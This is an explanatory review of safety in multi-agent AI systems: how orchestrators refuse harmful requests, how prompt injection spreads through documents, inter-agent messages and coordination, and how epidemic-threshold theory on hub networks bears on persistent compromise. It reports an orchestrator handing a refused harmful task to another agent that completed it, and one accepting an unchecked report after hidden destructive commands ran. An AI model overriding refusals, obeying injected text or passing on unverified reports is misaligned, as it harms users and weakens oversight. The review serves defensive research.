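Almost all of CoAct-1's refusals came from the orchestrator, which refused more often when subtasks were larger. It refused 5 of 80 tasks when each subtask could take at most two steps, and 15 when it had to hand over the whole job as one subtask of up to 20 steps. Ding and colleagues think that writing out a complete plan makes the risky part visible. The orchestrator still let most of the tasks through in both cases.

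A refusal also protects the team only if the software treats it as final. In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) gave openly harmful requests to three frameworks with a central planner, using GPT-4o. The planner stopped 79% of the tasks in LangGraph and 87% in OpenAI Agents. In Magentic-One, the software was not programmed to halt when the planner refused to write a plan, so it called the other agents anyway. Those agents stopped 52% of the tasks.

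Arora and colleagues also saw orchestrators override refusals by the agents below them. In one LangGraph run, an agent refused a harmful task, and the orchestrator gave it to another agent, which completed it. This was uncommon, but it means adding specialists can give a harmful request more chances to succeed.

The orchestrator doesn't always stop more harmful requests than the agents below it. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, planners stopped between 0% and 43% of the same requests, depending on the framework, while the agents below them stopped between 38% and 82%.

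### Topology mattered little for the strongest model

Hagag and colleagues ran the browser tasks on six models, the desktop tasks on three and the coding tasks on two. The table shows the share of harmful browser tasks completed.

| Model | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 35% | 26% | 36% |
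| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

For GPT-5.4, topology made almost no difference in the browser. In the coding tests, the single agent, star and mesh completed no harmful tasks, and the chain completed 1.2%. On the desktop, the star and mesh each completed three of 44 tasks, and the single agent and chain each completed five. Topology could have little effect because GPT-5.4 nearly always refused.

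But agents can do harm without completing a harmful task. When a GPT-5.4 orchestrator wrote a detailed sequence of browser actions for one executor, the planning refusal rate was 61%, compared with 93% for the single agent. The team completed only 3% of the harmful tasks but took at least one harmful action in 28% of them, compared with 3% for the single agent. When the orchestrator passed on a high-level goal instead, the team took a harmful action in 6% of tasks. Good safety training appears to reduce the risk from delegation but doesn't always remove it.

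In all these experiments by Hagag and colleagues, a malicious user makes a harmful request directly. No agent is compromised, and no outside document contains hidden instructions. The results therefore show how well teams refuse harmful requests, but they don't directly measure how an injected prompt spreads. An orchestrator that can judge a user's request may still accept a malicious instruction in a report from one of its own agents.

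### Injected prompts inside a team

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested injected prompts in a team of AI agents that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator directs five specialists, which handle retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and the final output. The attacker can plant text in material the agents read but does not control the agents.

The researchers tried 14 types of attack, with 50 versions of each. An attack succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted role.

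| Route of attack | Types | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| User's request to the orchestrator | 3 | 19% |
| Documents and other tool outputs | 4 | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% |
| Orchestrator's coordination of the team | 3 | 28% |

The attacks on coordination tried to make the orchestrator send work to the wrong agent, accept a corrupted result or keep a compromised job running. Paul and Nandy consider them the most damaging, because they can turn the compromise of one agent into a failure of the whole system. That inference is reasonable given the orchestrator's role, but the success rate measures only what the target agent did, not how many others followed or whether the final output changed.

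The difference between 31% and 28% is also too small to rank the two routes. The rates come from 200 and 150 attempts, so chance could easily produce a three-point gap. Each rate is the highest among three older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), so the rates are higher than a typical model's and may come from different models.

The categories also overlap, because two of the four attacks through messages target the orchestrator. Those two succeeded 28% and 26% of the time, while the other two, which can target any agent, succeeded 36% and 34% of the time. Together, all the attacks on the orchestrator through messages or coordination had an average success rate of 27.6%, compared with 35% for the two that can target any agent. The orchestrator may therefore be slightly harder to fool than other agents, although this gap could also be due to chance.

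Paul and Nandy tested only one network, so their results can't show whether a team with an orchestrator is safer than a chain or a mesh. Liang and colleagues compared five topologies and found that injected content reached privileged agents through intermediaries in all of them.

An orchestrator can also let harm through by accepting a report without checking it. In a case from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a user asked for more disk space, and the installed clean-up tool contained hidden destructive commands. The orchestrator listed the tool's files without opening the script, then gave the whole job to an agent falsely labelled as a leading model. That agent read the script, ran it in its supposed safe mode and reported that it had freed 476 MB. The orchestrator accepted the report without asking another agent to verify it. It could have checked both before and after the script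 ran, though a single case can't show how common this failure is.

Defences can fail in a similar way if they verify the sender but not the message. Paul and Nandy report that signing each message and recording its origin reduced successful injection between agents from 31% to 2.8%. Such a large effect is surprising, because an agent that has followed a poisoned document can still sign its own messages correctly. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *MESA* that authentication can't establish whether a message is truthful. Paul and Nandy found signing less effective against attacks on the orchestrator's coordination, which still succeeded 18% of the time. A separate monitor for unusual communication patterns reduced that rate to 4.5%.

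A supervisor's ability to check a message depends partly on what else it can see. Li and colleagues replaced the messages on one link at a time with false information rather than instructions. In a customer service team where different agents held the customer's records and the refund policy, the attack succeeded about 35% of the time in a one-way chain and 10% in a mesh where every agent could write to every other. When agents debated a question they could all read, the average success rate was at most about 7%.

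### Does central checking contain ordinary errors?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, report that errors grew, relative to a single agent, by a factor of 17.2 in teams of independent agents but only 4.4 in centralised teams with an orchestrator. The factor was 7.8 in decentralised teams, whose agents debated directly, and 5.1 in hybrid teams, which had both an orchestrator and direct links. The study covered 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. The benchmarks included financial analysis, web research and software engineering, and every type of team had the same tools and overall computing budget.

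These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced as they worked. Task failure rates differed far less, so the figures do not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

| Team | Error amplification | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52.3% |
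| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 53.7% |

Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents, and independent teams about 1.18 times as often. Error amplification also did not significantly predict performance on its own once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency and the amount of communication. The 17.2 figure is therefore a poor guide to how much an orchestrator improves the final result.

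Independent and centralised teams both had a centre linked to all the other agents. In independent teams, the centre only joined the agents' answers together, while in centralised teams an orchestrator compared them and could ask for more work. Independent teams left out necessary information in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. The rate was 11.2% for decentralised teams, whose agents checked one another, so peer checking can achieve much of the same benefit without an orchestrator.

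Kim and colleagues studied ordinary mistakes. An attacker can write a false report that looks consistent with the others, or target the orchestrator itself, so central checking would probably contain deliberate attacks less well than it contained these mistakes.

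## Why can even a weak infection persist in a network with hubs?

A weak infection can persist because hubs catch it more often than other nodes and pass it to more neighbours. In simple models, a few hubs can sustain an infection that would quickly die out if every node had the average number of links. Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani reached this result in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), while trying to explain why computer viruses were so rare yet lasted so long.

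### The puzzle of rare but persistent viruses

In the early 1990s, IBM researchers monitored virus incidents on several hundred thousand PCs. White, Kephart and Chess (1995) reported in *Computer Viruses* that less than 10% of the thousands of known viruses had ever appeared in an incident. Even the most common ones caused fewer than one incident per 1,000 machines per quarter.

Computer viruses that did spread could last a long time, even though antivirus software was usually on sale within days or weeks of the first report. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analysed reports of 814 viruses in the magazine *Virus Bulletin* from February 1996 to March 2000. Many viruses disappeared within two months. After that, the number of survivors fell exponentially, with a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for viruses that infected documents or the boot sectors of disks, and 6 to 9 months for those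 that infected program files.

The models of the time could explain why viruses survived for so long or why they infected so few machines, but could not easily explain both. In the simplest model, a virus survives if it infects new machines faster than users clean up infected ones, and the share of infected machines settles at 1 − (clean-up rate)/(infection rate). If the infection rate is 10% above the clean-up rate, about 9% of machines are infected. For one machine in 1,000 to be infected, the infection rate must be only 0.1% above the clean-up rate. Nearly every surviving virus would have needed rates this closely matched, which White (1998), in *Open Problems in Computer Virus Research*, called "a coincidence too remarkable to believe".

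### The threshold when all nodes have similar degrees

The simple model assumes that every node has about the same number of links. Let ρ be the prevalence, meaning the share of nodes that are infected, and let λ be the infection rate along each link divided by the recovery rate (the earlier β/μ). If time is measured in average infection lengths, infected nodes recover at a rate of 1, and prevalence changes as follows:

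rate of change of ρ = −ρ + λ⟨k⟩ρ(1 − ρ)

Here ⟨k⟩ is the average degree. The first term represents recoveries, and the second represents new infections. Each infected node has about ⟨k⟩ links and transmits along each at rate λ, but only a share 1 − ρ of its neighbours can still catch the infection.

Prevalence is steady when the two terms cancel, which happens at ρ = 0 or ρ = 1 − 1/(λ⟨k⟩). The second value is positive only if λ is greater than 1/⟨k⟩, so the epidemic threshold is 1/⟨k⟩.

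The formula works well for networks without hubs. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated infections on a random network where nodes had six links on average and most had close to that number. The formula predicts a threshold of 0.167, and they found 0.164.

### Grouping nodes by degree

When degrees vary widely, a single prevalence for the whole network hides the difference between hubs and other nodes. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani therefore grouped the nodes by degree. Let P(k) be the share of nodes that have k links, and ρₖ the share of those nodes that are infected. Let Θ be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an infected node. Then, for each degree:

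rate of change of ρₖ = −ρₖ + λk(1 − ρₖ)Θ

A node with k links has k ways to catch the infection, and each link leads to an infected neighbour with probability Θ. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the steady prevalence at each degree:

ρₖ = λkΘ / (1 + λkΘ)

This rises with k, so hubs are infected more of the time than other nodes.

Next we calculate Θ, which is usually higher than the overall prevalence because a random link tends to lead to a well-connected node. Suppose that 98% of the nodes in a large network have 4 links and 2% have 196. For every 100 nodes, the ordinary ones have 98 × 4 = 392 link ends in total, and the hubs have 2 × 196 = 392. A random link therefore leads to a hub half the time, even though only 2% of the nodes are hubs.

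More generally, a node with 50 links is at the end of 50 times as many links as a node with one. If nodes connect without regard to one another's degree, a random link leads to a node of degree k with probability kP(k)/⟨k⟩. Multiplying this by the prevalence at each degree and adding up gives Θ:

Θ = (1/⟨k⟩) × Σ kP(k) × λkΘ / (1 + λkΘ)

Θ appears on both sides because the infection must sustain itself. Θ = 0, with nobody infected, is always a solution. To find out whether there is another, we can look at very small Θ, where the denominator is almost 1 and the right-hand side is approximately λ(⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩)Θ. Here ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared degrees (the second moment).

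If λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is less than 1, the right-hand side is always smaller than Θ, so the infection cannot replace itself and dies out. If it is greater than 1, the right-hand side starts out larger than Θ. But it must be smaller by the time Θ reaches 1, because no group of nodes can be more than 100% infected. The two sides are therefore equal somewhere in between, and at that point the infection persists. The threshold is

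λ = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩.

The degree is squared because a node's links affect both how easily it catches the infection and how widely it spreads it. A node with ten times as many links is about ten times as likely to catch a rare infection, and can then pass it to ten times as many neighbours. If every node has the same degree k, the formula reduces to k/k² = 1/k, as before.

In the network where 2% of nodes are hubs, the node at the end of a random link has an average of (4 + 196)/2 = 100 links, so the threshold is 0.01. If every node had about the average of 7.84 links, the threshold would be 0.128, so the hubs lower it by a factor of nearly 13.

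### Why the second moment can grow without limit

In a scale-free network, P(k) is proportional to k^−γ, where γ is the exponent of the power law. A smaller exponent means more hubs. Degree k contributes k²P(k) to the second moment, an amount proportional to k^(2−γ).

These contributions add up to a finite number only when the exponent γ is above 3, because only then do they shrink quickly enough as the number of links increases. When γ is 3, nodes with 10 to 100 links contribute as much as nodes with 100 to 1,000, and so does every further tenfold range. The second moment therefore keeps growing as larger hubs appear, in proportion to the logarithm of the maximum degree. When γ is 2.5, each tenfold range contributes about 3.2 times as much as the one before, so the second moment grows much faster.

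For exponents above 2 and up to 3, the average degree ⟨k⟩ stays finite, but ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the largest hubs grow. The threshold ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ therefore falls towards zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani put the exponent for the Internet and the web at about 2.5.

The effect is already large at finite sizes. Take an exponent of 2.5, a minimum degree of 4 and a maximum degree of K. Treating degree as a continuous quantity, as in Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, turns the sums into integrals from 4 to K:

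⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ = ∫k^(−1.5)dk / ∫k^(−0.5)dk = (1/2 − 1/√K) / (√K − 2) = 1/(2√K)

| Maximum degree | Average degree | Second moment | Threshold | Threshold if all nodes had the average degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.7 | 194 | 0.050 | 0.103 |
| 1,000 | 11.2 | 711 | 0.016 | 0.089 |
| 10,000 | 11.8 | 2,352 | 0.005 | 0.085 |

If every node had the minimum degree of 4, the threshold would be 0.25, which is 50 times the figure in the last row. Part of that gap comes from the higher average degree. With this effect removed, as in the last column, the hubs still lower the threshold by a factor of 2 in the first row and 17 in the last. Raising the maximum degree from 100 to 10,000 adds only about two links to the average node but cuts the threshold to a tenth of its value.

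### Persistence with few infected nodes

A low threshold makes it easy for an infection to survive, but it doesn't mean that many nodes will be infected. For the network in the last row, with λ at 0.01 (twice the threshold), the equations above give a prevalence of only 0.6%. If all nodes had similar degrees, an infection at twice its threshold would settle at a prevalence of 50%.

The infection survives mainly among the best-connected nodes. A node with 4 links is infected about 0.2% of the time, one with 100 links 5% of the time, one with 1,000 links 34% and one with 10,000 links 84%. A random link leads to an infected node about 5% of the time, nine times the share of all nodes that are infected. Most nodes are rarely infected and recover before passing the infection on, but hubs are reinfected so often that they keep spreading it.

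In a network with hubs, an infection can persist at low prevalence without fine tuning of λ. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied a network that grows by adding nodes with three links each, where new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. Its degree distribution has an exponent of 3, and its average degree is 6. When λ is small and the network is very large, the prevalence is approximately 2e^(−1/(3λ)). It is between 0.1% and 1% when λ is between about 0.044 and 0.063, so one virus can be 43% more infectious than another and both will still be rare. In a network where every node has six links, the same prevalences require λ to be between 0.1668 and 0.1684, a range of less than 1%.

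Simulations on networks of up to 8.5 million nodes showed the same exponential pattern, although the best-fitting constant was 2.5 instead of 3. As in the survival data, the share of simulated outbreaks still active dropped at first and then fell exponentially, because in a finite network there eventually comes a moment when, by chance, no node is infected. Outbreaks lasted longer in larger networks.

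The model plausibly explains the virus data, but the evidence for it is indirect. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani had no map of the contacts through which the viruses spread. They inferred that these contacts were scale-free because email travels over the Internet and all types of virus had similar survival curves. Their later review, *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, cites a study of one community's email network that found an exponent close to 2. But email can't explain the boot-sector viruses, which spread mainly on floppy disks and made up all ten of the most common viruses in IBM's 1994–95 data. These would have spread through the network of people who swapped disks, and the shape of that network was unknown.

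Low prevalence had other possible explanations. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) suggested that infections stayed rare in well-protected businesses because staff who found one infected machine then checked its neighbours. White considered whether changes in operating systems and antivirus habits kept interrupting outbreaks before they reached a steady level. That would explain low prevalence without hubs, but White thought it did not explain why so few viruses had spread at all.

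### When is the threshold actually zero?

The threshold is zero only in the limit of an infinite network with unlimited hubs. Every real network has a largest hub, so the formula gives a threshold above zero. Very large hubs occur only in very large networks. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) finds that when nodes connect without regard to degree and the exponent is 3 or less, the maximum degree grows roughly with the square root of the number of nodes, so a maximum degree of 10,000 implies around 100 million nodes.

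The derivation also relies on an approximation. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues explain that grouping nodes by degree treats the network as if its links were constantly rearranged while each node kept the same number of them. This is reasonable when contacts change much faster than the infection spreads, but the threshold can differ when links are fixed.

### Protecting random nodes and protecting hubs

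Protecting random nodes barely raises the threshold because it leaves most of the hubs in place. If a random half of the nodes become immune, each infected node can infect half as many neighbours, so the threshold in the largest worked example only doubles, from 0.005 to 0.01. By the method in Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Immunization of complex networks*, protecting the 0.8% of nodes with more than 100 links raises it to about 0.06. Dezső and Barabási showed in *Halting viruses in scale-free networks* that a defender doesn't need to identify every hub. They studied cures that give no lasting immunity, on an infinite network with an exponent of 3. Curing all infected nodes at the same rate left the threshold at zero, but any policy that cured nodes faster the more links they had raised it above zero.

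A defender can find hubs without a map of the network by picking nodes at random and protecting one random neighbour of each. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues describe this method as very effective. It works because a random link tends to lead to a well-connected node, which is also why the infection persists.

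## When does a network with hubs still have an epidemic threshold?

Every finite network has an epidemic threshold, but hubs can push it very low. How low depends mostly on whether recovered nodes can be reinfected and on how many neighbours a hub can infect at a time.

The degree-based formula from the previous section, ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, does not account for repeated contact between the same neighbours in a fixed network. Repeated contact hinders the infection slightly, because the neighbour that infected a node is often still infected, which leaves the node one fewer neighbour to infect. But it also helps the infection, because the neighbours a node infected can reinfect it after it recovers. *Epidemic threshold for the SIS model on networks* (2009) includes this reinfection in its calculation. Reinfection makes little difference for a node with three links, but a hub may have hundreds of neighbours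 that can reinfect it.

### The spectral threshold

To account for fixed links, Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, gave every node its own probability of being infected and followed these probabilities over short time steps. They first published the approach in 2003. While the infection is rare, the update is approximately:

new probability = (1 − δ) × old probability + β × sum of the neighbours' old probabilities

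Here δ is the chance of recovery per step and β is the chance of transmission along a link. Adding up the neighbours' infection probabilities is the same as multiplying by the adjacency matrix, which in the long run scales the probabilities by the spectral radius at each step. The infection therefore shrinks if β times the spectral radius is less than δ, so the threshold for λ = β/δ is one divided by the spectral radius.

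This calculation assumes that the states of neighbouring nodes are independent, which isn't true in a fixed network. Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley, in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics*, proved half of the result without that assumption. They compared the infection with an imaginary one in which a node can hold any number of copies, much like the copy count in the first section, except that each copy also disappears at a rate of 1. The real infection can never outgrow the imaginary one, and the imaginary one dies out if λ × spectral radius is below 1. In a network of *n* nodes, the average time to extinction is then at most

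(ln *n* + 1) / (1 − λ × spectral radius),

measured in average infection lengths. For 100 nodes at half the threshold, that is about 11. As the first section noted, an infection above the threshold may die out too.

### How a lone star keeps an infection alive

In a star, a hub is linked to *k* neighbours that have no other links. If λ is small, the hub infects about λ*k* of them while it is infected, and each has a chance of about λ of reinfecting the hub after it recovers. Each infection of the hub therefore leads to about λ²*k* later ones. This number exceeds 1 when λ is above 1/√*k*, the reciprocal of the star's spectral radius.

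*Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, by Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, gives the steady state above this point. The hub is infected for a share (λ²*k* − 1)/(λ(1 + λ*k*)) of the time, and each neighbour for a share (λ²*k* − 1)/(λ*k*(1 + λ)). With 100 neighbours and λ at 0.2, the hub is infected 71% of the time and each neighbour 12.5%. The degree-based formula puts this star's threshold at about 0.02, which is five times too low, because it assumes that half of the hub's links lead to a hub when they all lead to neighbours with only one link each.

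These steady states ignore chance, which can end the infection early. Ganesh and colleagues proved that if λ is any fixed multiple of 1/√*k*, the infection still dies out in a time that grows only with the logarithm of *k*. For it to last, λ²*k* has to be large. Cota, Mata and Ferreira (2018) use an approximate lifetime of 2e^(λ²*k*) infection lengths in *Robustness and fragility of the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic models on complex networks*. By this estimate, a hub with 400 links sustains a weak infection (λ = 0.05) for about 5 infection lengths, one with 1,600 links for about 110, and one with 3,600 for about 16,000.

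### Reinfection matters most for steep power laws

When a power law's exponent is above 3, the degree-based formula gives a threshold above zero even in an infinite network. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras showed that this is wrong for the SIS model on fixed networks. The spectral radius of a large random network with a power-law degree distribution is roughly the larger of ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ and the square root of the maximum degree. For exponents above 2.5, the square root is larger, so the threshold is about 1/√(maximum degree). Whatever the exponent, the threshold falls to zero as the network grows, because the largest hub keeps growing. That hub and its neighbours behave like an isolated star, except that the infection can escape through the neighbours' other links.

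In the SIR model, a hub can be infected only once. With λ at 0.2, a hub with 100 neighbours infects about 17 of them on average, then recovers permanently. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras simulated this model on networks of three sizes with an exponent of 4.5. Large outbreaks began near λ = 0.31 at every size, as the degree-based formula for SIR, ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩), predicts. One divided by the spectral radius would have put the thresholds at 0.11, 0.08 and 0.06.

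| Exponent | SIS threshold as the network grows | SIR threshold as the network grows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.5 | Falls to zero, as ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ | Falls to zero |
| 2.5 to 3 | Falls to zero, as 1/√(maximum degree) | Falls to zero |
| Above 3 | Falls to zero, as 1/√(maximum degree) | Stays above zero |

The last row is an exception to the claim, described in the first section, that a network's shape affects the threshold of many different models only through the spectral radius. The spectral threshold is still a safe limit for SIR, though it may be far stricter than necessary. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* (Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, 2008) proves that an SIR outbreak with few initial infections stays small when λ is below one divided by the spectral radius.

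Castellano and Pastor-Satorras think their SIS result matters little for human disease because people's contacts change quickly. It probably matters more for AI agents, since developers often hard-code the links between them.

### Can separate hubs keep one another infected?

An infection can survive around one hub without becoming an epidemic, because the share of nodes it affects could shrink to zero as the network grows. Chatterjee and Durrett (2009), in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions*, proved that the share stays above zero in random networks with a power-law exponent above 3 and at least three links per node. If every node starts infected, then for any λ above zero, a fixed share of nodes is still infected after a time that grows almost exponentially with network size.

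Their proof tracks the many hubs whose degree exceeds a small power of the network's size:

1. A hub that has infected enough of its neighbours stays active for an exponentially long time.
2. Any two nodes are at most a few multiples of ln *n* links apart, so an active hub has a reasonable chance of reaching one that has lost the infection.
3. Active hubs restart inactive ones faster than they go out, so more than three quarters of the hubs remain active.

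The share of infected nodes can still be tiny. For an exponent of 4, Chatterjee and Durrett's bounds imply that halving a small λ cuts that share by a factor of roughly 8 to 32.

Some physicists continued to argue for a threshold above zero because hubs in such networks are rarely linked to each other. Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2013), in *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks*, replied that an infection can travel between hubs through a chain of ordinary nodes, and estimated how often it does. At λ = 0.1, each extra node in the chain makes a crossing 11 times rarer, so with three nodes between two hubs, the infection gets across about once in 13,000 infection lengths. By the star approximation, a hub with 400 links loses the infection after about 110 infection lengths, usually long before a crossing, but one with 900 links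 keeps it for about 16,000, which is longer than the average wait. Real networks usually have several routes between hubs, so crossings should be more frequent.

As a network grows, the distance between hubs increases only logarithmically, while the time an infection survives around a hub increases exponentially with the hub's degree. Boguñá and colleagues conclude that the SIS threshold vanishes in any random network with short distances whose degree distribution falls more slowly than an exponential. *Comment on "Nature of the Epidemic Threshold"* (2013) objected that their equation allows infection only at nodes with more than ln *N* links, where *N* is the number of nodes, and that these nodes are too few to count as an epidemic. *Reply to Lee et al.* (2014) answered that the nodes carrying the infection between hubs must also be infected at times. Chatterjee and Durrett's proof supports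 the reply, at least for the networks it covers.

### Finite size

Zhou, Fu and Wang's *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* credits May and Lloyd with first pointing out that a finite scale-free network has a positive threshold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated that for such a network with 10,000 nodes and a degree exponent of 2.5, the threshold is still only about a tenth of that for a network with the same average degree whose nodes have similar degrees.

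The gap narrows in smaller networks. The formulas give a ratio of about a quarter for 1,000 nodes and a half for 100. In a system of 100 agents, heavy-tailed links would therefore make persistence easier, but not dramatically.

The results for steep power laws apply only to much larger networks. With an exponent of 4 and at least three links per node, the largest hub has roughly 3 × *N*^(1/3) links. A hub with 3,600 links, which could sustain an infection at λ = 0.05 for a long time, would typically appear only in a network of about 1.7 billion nodes. But an engineer could build a star with 3,600 outer agents, so for a designed system, the hub's actual number of links is more informative than the exponent of a fitted power law.

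### Clustering and long distances

*Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, by Eguíluz and Klemm, argues that real networks have a threshold because they are highly clustered: a node's neighbours are often linked to each other. Eguíluz and Klemm grew networks of 100,000 nodes in which each new node linked to a small group of currently active nodes. The degree distribution had an exponent of 3, as in a standard scale-free network, but infections died out unless λ exceeded about 1/(⟨k⟩ − 1), or 0.2 for an average degree of 6. Hubs in these networks linked almost exclusively to nodes with few links. The average neighbour of a hub had about 5 links, compared with about 17 under random wiring.

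They also simulated infections on maps of the Internet from 1997, 1998 and 2000. The degree-based formula gave thresholds of 0.012, 0.009 and 0.007, but the thresholds in the simulations were at least ten times higher.

But a lack of links between hubs does not explain the threshold by itself. *Absence of Epidemic Threshold in Scale-Free Networks with Degree Correlations* (Boguñá, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2003) found no SIS threshold in infinite scale-free networks, even when nodes of some degrees link preferentially to nodes of others. A later explanation is that Eguíluz and Klemm's way of growing networks produces long distances between nodes, so one part of the network can't easily reinfect another. *Finite epidemic thresholds in fractal scale-free 'large-world' networks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2008) also found a threshold in a scale-free network with long distances, but that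 network was also highly clustered.

Eguíluz and Klemm's infection rule probably mattered too. In their model, a healthy node with at least one infected neighbour catches the infection with probability λ, however many of its neighbours are infected. A hub with many infected neighbours is therefore no more likely to be reinfected than a node with one. Some of their hubs had more than 1,000 links. The star approximation suggests that, under the standard SIS rule, such a hub could sustain an infection for tens of thousands of infection lengths at λ = 0.1, half the threshold they found. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because they saw no clear threshold when they applied it to randomly wired networks.

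### Limits on contacts and temporary immunity

Cota and colleagues tested how much the standard SIS result depends on how hubs catch and transmit infections. In one variant, they capped intake, as Eguíluz and Klemm had done. In another, an infected node broadcasts at rate λ to all its neighbours at once, instead of infecting each one independently. Both variants have the same degree-based and spectral thresholds as the standard model.

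In simulations, however, both had a positive threshold when the exponent was above 3. Isolated stars lost the infection quickly, in a time that grew roughly with the logarithm of the hub's degree. When the exponent was below 3, the threshold still fell towards zero, because hubs were close enough together to sustain the infection as a group.

An infection on a star dies out more easily when the hub broadcasts, because each broadcast infects either all of the hub's neighbours or none. If a hub has 100 healthy neighbours and λ is 0.1, each neighbour has a 9% chance of catching the infection directly from the hub before the hub recovers, in both the standard and the broadcast model. But the hub infects nobody 9% of the time in the standard model and 91% of the time in the broadcast model, where it otherwise infects everybody. With broadcasting, the hub therefore often fails many times in a row,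 and one of these runs eventually ends the infection.

He, Dhara and Mukherjee (2026) proved in *Waning Immunity Fails to Restore a Positive Epidemic Threshold on Power-Law Networks* that temporary immunity doesn't restore a positive threshold in these networks. This contradicts Ferreira, Sander and Pastor-Satorras (2015), who concluded in *Collective versus hub activation of epidemic phases on networks* that it does when the exponent is large. A lone star loses the infection fairly soon under temporary immunity, but large power-law networks also contain hubs connected to other hubs. While some of these hubs are immune, others remain infected and can reinfect them once their immunity ends.

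The proof also works with capped intake, which overturns part of what Cota and colleagues found. According to He and colleagues, the threshold stays at zero even when capped intake is combined with temporary immunity. Removing the immunity can only help the infection, so capped intake alone can't restore a threshold either. The proof does not cover broadcasting.

For networks of realistic size, though, the simulations are still the better guide. For a hub with *k* neighbours, each of which has *k* further neighbours, the longest lifetime the proof guarantees is e^(*k*^(1/1600)). For this to reach even e², or about 7 infection lengths, *k* must be 2^1600, a number with 482 digits. The infection may well persist in much smaller networks, but the proof can't establish that.

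Limiting how much each node sends preserves an epidemic threshold more reliably than limiting how much it receives. Cota and colleagues expect a positive threshold for every exponent if each infected node can produce only a bounded number of infections per unit of time, however many links it has. This agrees with the earlier proof that a network's shape does not affect initial growth when each sender has a fixed total influence.

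### What the conditions mean for agents

None of these papers studied language models, so everything that follows is inference. Whether SIS or SIR is the better model depends on how an operator cleans a compromised agent. If the operator only wipes the agent's context, the same injected prompt can compromise it again, as in SIS. If the operator also installs a filter that reliably blocks the prompt, the agent is immune, as in SIR. A correction that later drops out of the agent's context gives only temporary immunity, as in the model by Niu and colleagues.

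In the star with 100 neighbours and λ at 0.2, about 12 or 13 neighbours are infected at any time. They reinfect a wiped hub after an average of 0.4 infection lengths, so wiping only the hub achieves very little. Making the hub immune ends the infection, because its neighbours have no other route to one another.

The threshold also depends on the direction of the links. Suppose 100 outer agents can all write to a hub, and the hub can write back to *w* of them. An infection that leaves the hub can return only through those *w* agents, so the spectral radius is √*w*. The table compares three such hubs with one that can write to all 100 agents but reads from none.

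| Hub | Spectral radius | Threshold for λ | Agents an infected hub can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads from 100, writes to 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Reads from 100, writes to 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Reads from 100, writes to none | 0 | None; it always dies out | 0 |
| Reads from none, writes to 100 | 0 | None; it always dies out | 100 |

In the third row, a message from a compromised outer agent may compromise the hub, but the infection can go no further. A count of links that ignores direction would still rank this hub, with its 100 links, as the most dangerous agent in the system. If it writes the final answer or controls tools, it could still do harm and needs protection. The hub in the last row cannot catch the infection from its 100 neighbours, but an attacker who reaches it some other way can expose them all at once.

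When a hub writes to everyone, the better model depends on why λ is low. If the hub always forwards the prompt but each reader rarely obeys it, the readers' responses are roughly independent and the standard SIS model fits. If the hub rarely forwards the prompt but the readers nearly always obey, the broadcast model fits better. The infection would then be less likely to persist, but a single message could compromise the whole team. An orchestrator that writes to one agent at a time has limited output, which reduces both risks.

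A context window can limit what a hub absorbs. If ten copies of a prompt are no more persuasive than one, the hub's intake is capped, as in Cota and colleagues' model. The window may also be too small for all the incoming messages. If the hub reads a random 25 of every 100 messages, it reads a quarter as many infected ones, and the star's threshold rises from 0.1 to 1/√25 = 0.2. A compromised agent could undo this by sending more messages than the others, unless the system limits how many each sender can place in the window.

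## What changes when an agent must hear from several neighbours before it is persuaded?

Shortcuts between distant parts of the network become less effective at spreading a false claim, and a hub with many honest neighbours can become hard to persuade. Tightly knit groups may spread the claim further, because their members can repeat it to one another. A hub that an attacker already controls usually remains dangerous. Language models differ widely in how many neighbours they must hear a claim from before they accept it, so the same network can be safe with one claim or model and unsafe with another.

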